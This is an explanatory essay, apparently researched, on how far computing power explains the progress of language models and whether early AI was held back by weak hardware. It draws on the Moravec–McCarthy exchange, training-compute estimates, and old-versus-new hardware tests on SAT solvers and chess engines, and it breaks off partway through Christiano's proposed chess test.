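# Does computing power alone explain the progress of large language models, and was early AI held back by a lack of it?

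## What compute, algorithms and data are, and what the two claims say

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a field of research since the 1950s, and for most of that time it progressed more slowly than its founders had hoped. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved quickly since about 2018. Researchers disagree about how far computing power explains either the slow progress or the recent improvement.

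The disagreement is about fifty years old. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that human-level machines would need roughly a million times more processing power than the computers of the day had. John McCarthy, who had named the field, replied in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the power. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Language models have reopened the question because their developers have applied ever more computing power to methods that look simple.

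### How a language model learns, and what the training costs

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It does this for billions or trillions of tokens.

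The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5, 2.30 if *p* was 0.1, and zero if the model was certain of the correct token. A model's loss usually means the average of this number over many tokens, as in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). This average cannot fall to zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

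Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. This count is a total, whereas chip makers quote a rate, FLOP per second. "Compute" can also mean the chips themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

A short rule gives the training compute of most language models, and Kaplan and colleagues show where it comes from. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, the total is

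*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

In 2024, Meta released Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters that it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out, for instance, the cost of relating the tokens of a long passage to one another. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for it, and the developers' own detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher. Some models, which go by the name of mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For these, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, *N* should include only the active parameters. (Epoch AI is a research institute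 that collects data on AI models.)

The compute used to train a model depends on both its size and the amount of training data. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists two models with 8 billion parameters each, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 36 trillion, so the second took 36 times as much compute to train. Developers can also split the same amount of compute differently between size and data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with their own Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two runs used about the same compute. Knowing which split works better is knowledge about method, which more hardware doesn't provide.

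### Algorithms, data and the stages of training

"Algorithms" in this debate covers every part of the method: how the network is designed, how its parameters are adjusted, and how the budget is divided. The usual example is the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM goes through text one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the tokens of a passage to each other directly.

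Data means the training text and what developers do to it before training. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers divided their web pages into batches of 30 million documents and deleted any line that occurred more than six times in a batch, which removed many navigation menus and cookie warnings. The 6*ND* rule does not reflect this kind of work, because a token from a cookie warning adds as much to the compute total as a token from a physics textbook.

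Everything described so far belongs to pre-training, the first and general stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that has only been pre-trained is awkward to use. If asked for the capital of Peru, it may well continue with four more quiz questions instead of answering, because quizzes on the web list one question after another. In post-training, developers train the model further, for example on good answers that people have written, on human ratings of its replies, or on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

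In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model produces attempts and the training program rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one prediction pass to produce the attempts, another to run a reference model over them, and the usual compute for training on them. These take 2, 2 and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is about 10, compared with 6 for ordinary training, if the program trains on each attempt once.

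Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave a sugar cube, while one that wrote out its reasoning first went through a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before giving the correct answer, a coffee bean. Producing each token of text takes about 2*N* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and an answer with a hundred times as many tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much compute.

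Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates this count. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that the usual count includes only the smaller model's compute and omits the compute used for the larger one. A distilled model can therefore seem to have needed little compute even though it depends on a larger model that someone else trained.

### Effective compute

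Researchers need a common unit to compare the benefit of a better method with that of more compute. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of compute to train a model to a certain loss with an old method, but only 25 with a new one. The old method needs four times as much compute, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4. If the laboratory then uses 200 units with the new method, its effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gain, 200 × 4 = 800 units, because the old method would have needed 800 units to do as well.

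Effective compute has thus grown eightfold, from 100 to 800. Spending contributed a factor of 2 and the method a factor of 4. Since the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare them in doublings, with one from compute and two from the method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the 6*ND* rule. It multiplies the parameters and the tokens by factors that grow each year as methods improve, and the product of the adjusted parameters and tokens gives effective compute.

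The concept rests on assumptions that often fail. It treats the gain of 4 as fixed, but the same new method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 100 units and a factor of 20 at 10,000. The split between compute and method then becomes partly a matter of convention, because some of the laboratory's progress required both. The definition also assumes that the old method would reach the target with enough compute. If its progress levels off before then, the gain cannot be calculated. Cleaner data reduces the compute needed, just as a better network does, and much of the literature counts both as "algorithmic progress", a label that Epoch AI calls a bit of a misnomer.

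### The two claims, and three readings of each

The compute-shortage claim is that earlier AI progressed slowly mainly because computers were too weak. Moravec (1998) states a version of it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, writing that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The scale-alone claim is that more compute, applied to simple known methods, is enough to explain the progress of language models. Its supporters often add that AI has turned out easier to build than most researchers thought.

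Neither claim implies the other. Weak machines may have held AI back in 1975, and good ideas may still have produced much of the progress since 2017. Each claim can also mean that compute was necessary, that it was the largest contributor, or that it was sufficient.

| Reading | Compute-shortage claim | Scale-alone claim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | On the computers of the time, no available or discoverable method would have produced much faster progress. | Without the growth in compute, models as good as today's would not exist. |
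| Largest contributor | Weak computers slowed early AI more than missing ideas or missing data did. | Growth in compute accounts for more of the improvement than algorithms, data or post-training. |
| Sufficient | With modern computers and only the ideas they already had, early researchers would have progressed quickly. | Simple older methods with today's compute would give models about as good as today's. |

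The compute-shortage claim usually includes the word "mainly", so it belongs in the middle row, and the scale-alone claim belongs in the bottom one. People shift between the rows when they argue. McCarthy's reply to Moravec contains two different objections. When he doubted a billionfold increase in power, he was denying that compute was sufficient. Moravec could have agreed and still held that a millionfold increase was necessary. In his remark about existing computers, McCarthy denied that more compute was necessary at all. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", which is a claim about the largest contributor, and it counts both data and compute as scale.

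The scale-alone claim also depends on the year by which the "simple known methods" had to be known. If the year is 2012, the claim can't rely on the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Choosing 2020 makes the claim easier to defend, but it then explains less of the progress.

Evidence that compute was necessary is fairly easy to find, but it doesn't show that compute was sufficient. Suppose a farmer digs a canal to a dry field, and the next summer the field bears wheat. If he closes the canal, the wheat dies, so the water was necessary. But he had also bought better seed and manured the soil, and a neighbour on the same canal with poor seed harvests much less. To test whether water alone was enough, he would have to water the old seed in the old soil.

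Training Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), AI systems ran for several decades on computers of about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Even if every instruction did the work of one FLOP, such a machine would need about 1.2 trillion years to train Llama 3. More computing power was therefore necessary to train this model in this way. The calculation doesn't rule out a method that reaches the same abilities with less compute, which is what McCarthy had in mind, or show what the methods of 1990 would have achieved with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

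Comparing successive models does not by itself show how much of the improvement came from compute if the training data also changed. Meta used almost 50 times as much compute for the largest Llama 3 as for the largest Llama 2, but it also increased the training data from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion and filtered it more carefully. If a better comparison showed that two thirds of the improvement came from compute, compute would be the largest contributor but still not sufficient to explain all of the improvement.

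### What kinds of evidence can bear on the question

The most direct way to separate the effects of hardware and programs is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Ho and colleagues describe such a test for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, then counted the problems that each pairing solved. The results for the old solvers on the new hardware show how much hardware helps by itself. Such tests work best on narrow tasks with a clear score, though, and applying their results to language requires further argument.

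Controlled training experiments give more direct evidence. Researchers train many models from scratch and change one thing at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to vary size and data separately, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer network designs. The cost of such experiments limits their size. Epoch AI notes that the experiments in the 2025 paper used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, while its conclusions extend to 10²³. The largest of these experiments used about 38 million times less compute than Llama 3. If an improvement's effect depends on scale, a trend fitted to small models may be badly wrong for large ones.

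Statistical studies of released models avoid that problem because they cover real systems at full size. Ho and colleagues collected results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that relates loss to parameters, training tokens and year of publication. They attribute any improvement that size and data do not explain to the year, and so to better methods. This approach is suited to finding which factor contributed most. But compute and data grew over the same years as algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to separate. Laboratories also differ in the quality of their software. In the Epoch AI newsletter, a co-author of one such estimate concedes that he had in effect assumed equally good software at every laboratory at any given time, which he calls "clearly false".

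The compute figures are often guesses too. When a developer publishes neither parameters nor tokens, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time and by the speed it assumes the chips achieved, some 30 to 50% of their top speed. For OpenAI's GPT-4, even the training time comes from second-hand reports, and Epoch AI classes its estimate as one that may be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. An error in a model's compute figure causes an error in any estimate of how much its methods contributed.

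## The claim that AI stalled because computers were too slow

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a human. He expected the main problem to be programming. He thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. They did need more storage, and he guessed that 10⁹ bits, about 125 megabytes, would be enough. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day might finish the programming in fifty years if they threw nothing away. As a quicker way, he suggested building a machine that could learn like a child.

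His storage estimate was far too low for the method that eventually worked. Llama 3's 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, 6,500 times his estimate. His suggestion that the machine should learn has held up much better.

Moravec came to the opposite view about speed through his work on computer vision, which he began as McCarthy's doctoral student. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His robots stopped for up to 15 minutes after every metre to process images, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), an article about a New York magazine profile of him.

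### Moravec's argument of 1976

Moravec began his 1976 essay with animal intelligence. Vertebrates and molluscs separated when their common ancestor had only a primitive net of nerves, yet both lines produced clever species. In one film he describes, an octopus repeatedly fails to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, then holds the bowl with three arms and pulls out the cork with a fourth. Crows and ravens rival the higher mammals in intelligence, although they rely on different regions of the brain. Moravec reasoned that if evolution produced intelligence several times without a plan, it can't be very hard to construct, and engineers should be able to do the same.

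The argument's weak point is the number of attempts evolution made. In a 1998 exchange, Moravec himself put the number of survival experiments behind natural intelligence at up to 10¹⁸. Evolution's repeated success shows that a search on this scale can find intelligence, but a laboratory with one PDP-10 could not come close to that scale. The argument therefore supports his demand for more computing power better than it supports his optimism.

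Second, he compared AI with powered flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, he argued, but inventors with weak engines found it extremely difficult. With enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers could then improve the wings by experimenting with bad aeroplanes that at least got off the ground. He was only partly right about the history of flight. In 1903 Samuel Langley's piloted aircraft had an engine of about 52 horsepower and crashed into the Potomac. The Wright brothers flew nine days after its last attempt with about 12 horsepower, because they had worked out how to control an aircraft. They needed an engine too, but Langley's extra power did not make up for what he had not understood.

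In the second section of the essay, Moravec estimated how much power human vision takes. His unit was one simple operation, such as sharpening edges, applied to a whole picture of a million pixels. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he assumed a thousand operations per picture.
2. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
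3. On a PDP-10, a carefully hand-coded operation took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds, so the computer managed 1/160 of an operation a second.
4. The ratio is 10,000 ÷ (1/160), or 1.6 million.

A program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. Moravec allowed a factor of about ten for this and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s.

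Moravec also compared the brain and the computer as collections of switches. Forty billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, give 4 × 10¹³ bits a second, while he estimated at most about 10⁷ for the PDP-10. The gap was again roughly a million. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both assume that the brain uses its neurons efficiently, and he admitted that the data were scanty. In practice researchers had even less power, because several people shared each machine and most of them wrote in convenient but slow programming languages. Moravec reckoned that one user might get a thousandth of the machine's best performance.

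He expected the gap to close quickly. The price of electronic components had fallen tenfold every five years, and he thought cheap microprocessors would speed up the decline. He therefore expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a human brain in about ten years, by 1986.

Moravec thought that weak machines also led researchers to work on the wrong things. Because they could not run methods that needed a lot of computation, they spent their time looking for ones that needed little, even where there was no sign that such methods existed. With more power they could have tried rival methods and compared the results. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) made the stronger claim that the shortage was "creating problems where there are none" and making others impossibly hard. He added that researchers avoided the subject, partly out of wishful thinking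 and partly because they feared that funders would call AI impractical. As a result, he wrote, they used weaker computers than they had to. The largest scientific computers of the time were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 model he had measured, but they cost around 10 million dollars, while a new PDP-10 cost half a million.

That last point complicates the claim that AI stalled because computers were too slow. If AI laboratories thought they could do without the fastest machines and so did not ask for them, a belief about theory caused part of the shortage of computing power.

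### McCarthy's reply and the test he proposed

McCarthy wrote his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* within weeks. He doubted that more power was either necessary or sufficient, but conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec wanted. Their positions were therefore closer than their tone suggests.

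He rejected outright Moravec's statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. By Moravec's own numbers, one picture would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. On the newer KL-10 it would take 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could have run it on a single picture to show that it worked.

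This is a good objection, because a slow computer running a correct program still reaches the right answer, and nobody in 1976 had such a program for general vision. Moravec nevertheless kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions in his 1978 version.

McCarthy's calculation assumes that somebody has already finished the program. If a researcher needs a hundred attempts to get it right, and each takes 44 hours to run, testing them on one picture takes six months of uninterrupted machine time. If the program has to learn from a million pictures, going through them once takes about 5,000 years on the older machine. Memory was also a problem, because the PDP-10 that Moravec described held about 9.4 million bits. A million-pixel picture at eight bits per pixel would fill 85% of that before the program stored any result.

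Later experience supports McCarthy on some tasks and Moravec on others. In his 1998 paper, Moravec reported that several programs could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene. He rated the task at 10,000 MIPS, but researchers had demonstrated it on 10-MIPS machines in an hour or so, which is the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for. Moravec wrote that research careers were too short and computer memories too small for much more elaborate experiments. McCarthy's test thus rules out the idea that the solutions were already known in 1976, but researchers may have needed much faster machines to find them.

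### Thirty years at about 1 MIPS

Moravec's later evidence for the compute-shortage claim is historical. According to his 1998 paper, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program hardly rose above 1 MIPS. AI laboratories bought cheaper computers as computers improved, so the gain went into lower prices and larger numbers of machines. Moravec gives these figures in a chapter of his 1998 book:

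| Period | Typical price of a computer used for AI | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | A few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 MIPS |

He attributes most of the stall to funding. Defence funding was generous after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, then fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. Budgets recovered somewhat in the early 1980s but had to support many more research groups. He also blames habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. He compiled the figures himself, and they describe typical machines. The field's total computing power must have grown as the number of machines rose, but an individual program could not use it.

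After 1990 results came quickly. Programs read printed text and recognised continuous speech, and robots drove cross-country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. A 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years, longer than any laboratory would have given to one uncertain attempt.

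The methods also changed as computers got faster. At around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones came to learn everything that way. This fits Moravec's view that weak computers had pushed researchers towards hand-made shortcuts. Richard Sutton later drew a general rule from such cases in "The Bitter Lesson".

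Chess was the main exception to the stall. From 1960, computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers because chess was good advertising. By 1977 a program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec rated it at roughly 3 million MIPS, based on the approximately 16,000 instructions that ordinary chess programs spend on each position.

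Chess had the hardware that the rest of AI lacked, and it progressed steadily from 1956 to 1997, so it works as a rough comparison group. It is also unusually well suited to fast computers, because the rules are exact and a program can try out every move. Even so, Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and a store of openings and endings, along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. The timing cannot show how much each contributed, so later researchers ran old chess programs on new hardware.

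### Whether the timing shows a cause

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked which computer's speed was supposed to determine AI's progress. If it was the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the best machine available to anyone in the field, Moravec had to show that the best machines had stopped getting faster too. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors, before 1990.

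In 1992 Moravec himself tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Because the processors exchanged data slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. There were only a few supercomputers, and most were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency. This answers the factual question fairly well, though his evidence about the Connection Machine is largely personal experience.

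He partly accepted the dismissals. He sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. If 10 researchers shared the same budget, each would have a powerful enough supercomputer by year 14, but he did not believe that 10 people could do the necessary trial and error in time. He conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, other bottlenecks would appear. In his model, progress therefore depends on how many experiments people carry out as well as on how fast their machines are.

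Hanson also objected that the fields in which progress had followed hardware were not representative of AI. They were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they seemed to depend on computing power, and had chosen problems where they thought the program's knowledge was the limit. A correlation between hardware and progress in the fields they avoided is little evidence about the problems they chose. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake, because most human intelligence is unconscious and reproducing it takes both enormous speed and enormous knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on whether faster computers would help anyone collect that knowledge, he said only that computing power was the pacing factor under the conditions of the time.

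Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, gave Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. This government programme of the 1980s aimed to build computers that could make very many logical inferences per second, and Duch judged that not much came of it. Its failure is evidence against the claim that speed was enough, though a single project doesn't show that speed was useless elsewhere.

The 1990s brought changes other than faster computers. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. A 1-MIPS computer could not have run it in real time. But its developers also needed hundreds of hours of speech, recorded by thousands of volunteers, to train it, so computing power alone does not explain the system.

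### The rival explanations

In a 1973 survey for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed AI's disappointments largely on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with every step it looks ahead. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about 35 times as much work. A million times the computing power lets a program that tries everything look ahead fewer than four extra moves. If most problems were like this, Moravec's million-fold increase would have achieved very little.

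Chess programs limited the combinatorial explosion by ignoring lines of play that could not affect the result, and searching even a few moves further ahead greatly improved their play. In 1976, Moravec wrote that the work of finding a design grows exponentially with the number of parts, but that engineers can design small subassemblies and then combine them, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of stages. Lighthill's objection applies most strongly to programs that search blindly. Training a neural network instead adjusts all the parameters a little at a time, without ever listing the alternatives.

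Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that programs lacked knowledge, and that a program's performance depends mainly on knowledge of its subject and much less on its method of reasoning. His group built expert systems, which contain rules taken from human specialists. These worked usefully in narrow fields on the computers of the 1970s and 1980s, so hardware was not the limit everywhere. But people had to enter the knowledge by hand, which was slow for a single speciality and almost endless for common sense. Language models instead acquire knowledge from text, which takes enormous amounts of compute. Feigenbaum seems to have been right about what was missing, but his computers could not have run the method that eventually supplied it.

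McCarthy thought AI had stalled because it lacked theory. Moravec remembers him joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The best evidence for this view comes from Moravec's expectations. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks a few metres from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon, and Infobae reports that Moravec considered them a dead end. He expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules. Even in 1998 he wrote that more specialised designs seemed "much superior" to neural nets for robots. With a modern computer in 1988, he would probably have started with the wrong method.

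He could answer that with so much computing power he would have tried both and soon found out which worked, as his 1976 essay had proposed. That is plausible, but it makes compute a means of discovering ideas. It supports the view that more compute was necessary, and he would have to give up the view that the ideas of the time were sufficient.

A shortage of data may also have held early AI back. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English from the 1960s, contains about a million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than ten million times as much text, so the gap in data was at least as large as the gap in computing power that Moravec complained about. The two shortages overlap, however, because researchers in 1980 could not have stored that much text even if it had been digitized. Llama 3's training text takes up about 60 terabytes, at around four bytes per token, while a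 medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes of memory.

In Moravec's account, AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS because funding was lost, so lost funding is hardly a rival to the compute-shortage claim. Poor results in turn discouraged funders, as happened in Britain after Lighthill's survey, and smaller budgets then meant weaker machines. Whatever made the early results poor therefore also contributed to the later shortage of compute.

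Several of these explanations also involve hardware. Knowledge and data were scarce partly because computers could not store or process them. Only the lack of theory is largely a separate problem. Early AI therefore probably could not have followed the path that later succeeded without far better computers. It is much harder to say whether weak computers slowed it more than missing ideas did, because there was no period in which one changed and the other stayed the same.

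### Running a mind and training one

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's power twice, from about 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s, and again in 1998. His 1998 paper starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

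The retina may be a poor sample of the brain because it is highly specialised, as Anders Sandberg pointed out in the same peer commentary. His own rough count of signals between groups of neurons came to 10¹⁶. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

A larger problem is that Moravec was estimating the power needed to run a mind. Training one is a separate cost, and for language models it is by far the larger. Epoch AI puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a wide margin of error. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, a computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

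2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 6,000 years. Running a finished model is a different matter. Llama 3 uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the same computer could in principle produce over 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone speaks.

Moravec partly foresaw this, writing in 1998 that manufacturers might train robots on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the results into every machine. A factor of 1,000 cuts the 6,000 years to about six. But he based his forecasts of human-level machines on when an affordable computer would match the brain's speed, and did not account for the computation needed for training. If he had got his 10¹² operations a second in 1986, a training run like GPT-4's would have taken more than 600,000 years on that machine.

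For today's methods, then, the early shortage of compute was even worse than Moravec claimed. The same figures also give some support to McCarthy. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a human brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years, roughly one two-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. The comparison is unfair because evolution supplied part of the brain's design beforehand, but learning methods that need much less compute than today's may still be possible.

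## Old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones

Hardware and programs improved together, so we can't tell from history alone which of them held AI back. Where an old program still runs, researchers can separate the two by running it on a new computer and running a new program on an old computer. If the old program becomes about as strong as a modern one, its programmers had the right ideas and lacked hardware, as Moravec believed when he estimated that computers were about a million times too weak. If the new program is strong even on the old computer, the hardware was already good enough and ideas were missing.

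Running new programs on old computers has a serious weakness as a test, because programmers usually found and tuned those programs with far more compute than the old computers had. A strong result shows that an old computer could have run the program, but people who had only such computers might never have written it. Running old programs on new computers is biased too, because people wrote those programs for slow machines with little memory and might have written different ones if they had expected fast machines.

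### Logic solvers

SAT solvers, which work on logical formulas, suit this kind of test because they have shared a file format since the 1990s and solved problems are easy to count. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and on a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. On average they solved:

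| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer beat the old solvers on the new computer, by 94 problems solved to 80. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solves it, the teams tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

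The old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. About half of that improvement needed both, so it can't sensibly be credited to either one.

Twenty years of hardware improvements also helped some programs much more than others. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the style of several periods. His basic search program solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. With an extra step that simplifies the formula first, it solved 4 on the old computer and 45 on the new one. His version with clause learning, a technique from the late 1990s that records the cause of each dead end so that the search can avoid it later, solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

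The choice of problems may favour the new solvers, because the set draws on competitions of 2009 and 2012 and developers have often used it for tuning. On the other hand, the test left out the largest modern problems because the old computer couldn't hold them. The new solver that won the 2019 competition solved only 77 problems on the old computer, 29 fewer than another new solver. Fichte and colleagues suspect this was partly because it was tuned for modern hardware. In this field, at least, researchers around 2000 were short of both hardware and ideas.

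### A modern chess program on a 1990s computer

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75%, counting a draw as half a win. Kasparov was rated about 2,850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, hippke (2020) asked how little computing power would have been enough to beat Kasparov with better software. He had Stockfish 8, a 2016 program without a neural network, play about 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. To imitate a slower computer, he limited the number of positions the program could examine.

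The chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed, and still about 3,000 when slowed to the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer of 1997. Its rating dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS (million instructions per second), a speed that a 486 processor of 1994 could reach. IBM had used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

A year later he repeated the test with measured Stockfish speeds in place of MIPS ratings. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021), he started from a rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move and halved the compute twelve times. Some of the results were:

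| Positions per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The program lost 97 points over the first four halvings and 899 over the last four. Extra compute therefore helps a chess program much more when it has little than when it has plenty.

This time hippke estimated that home computers could have reached Kasparov's level in 1997, about nine years before the PC programs of the day did, and he thought the new estimate was closer to reality. The date remains uncertain. His own benchmarks show a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examining 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, the pace behind his starting figure, it would examine about 140,000 positions per move and have a rating of almost 3,000, which supports the earlier date. He also kept the memory constant, although very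 old machines would have had less.

The larger doubt is whether Stockfish could have been developed on old computers. Its developers test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games. Suppose a batch of 10,000 one-minute games takes a week on a computer that examines 7.8 million positions a second, about the speed of a four-core machine from 2020. The 1995 Pentium would need about 24 years to examine as many positions. Programmers of the time could have had the program search less deeply in test games, but they could not have refined it the way Stockfish's developers did.

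The difficulty is clearer with programs that learn. In the 2020 test, Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, had a rating of about 3,000 when run at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium. A 1990s computer could therefore have stored and used the trained network, but nobody could have trained it on such a machine.

### An old chess program on a modern server

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test in both directions. He wanted to separate better software, bigger computers, and software that merely suits bigger computers better. He proposed two matches:

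1. The old program plays on its own hardware, and the tester reduces the new program's compute until the two are level. This measures how far software has improved at the old task.
2. The new program plays on its own hardware, and the tester increases the old program's compute until it can compete. This measures the improvement together with the adaptation to bigger computers.

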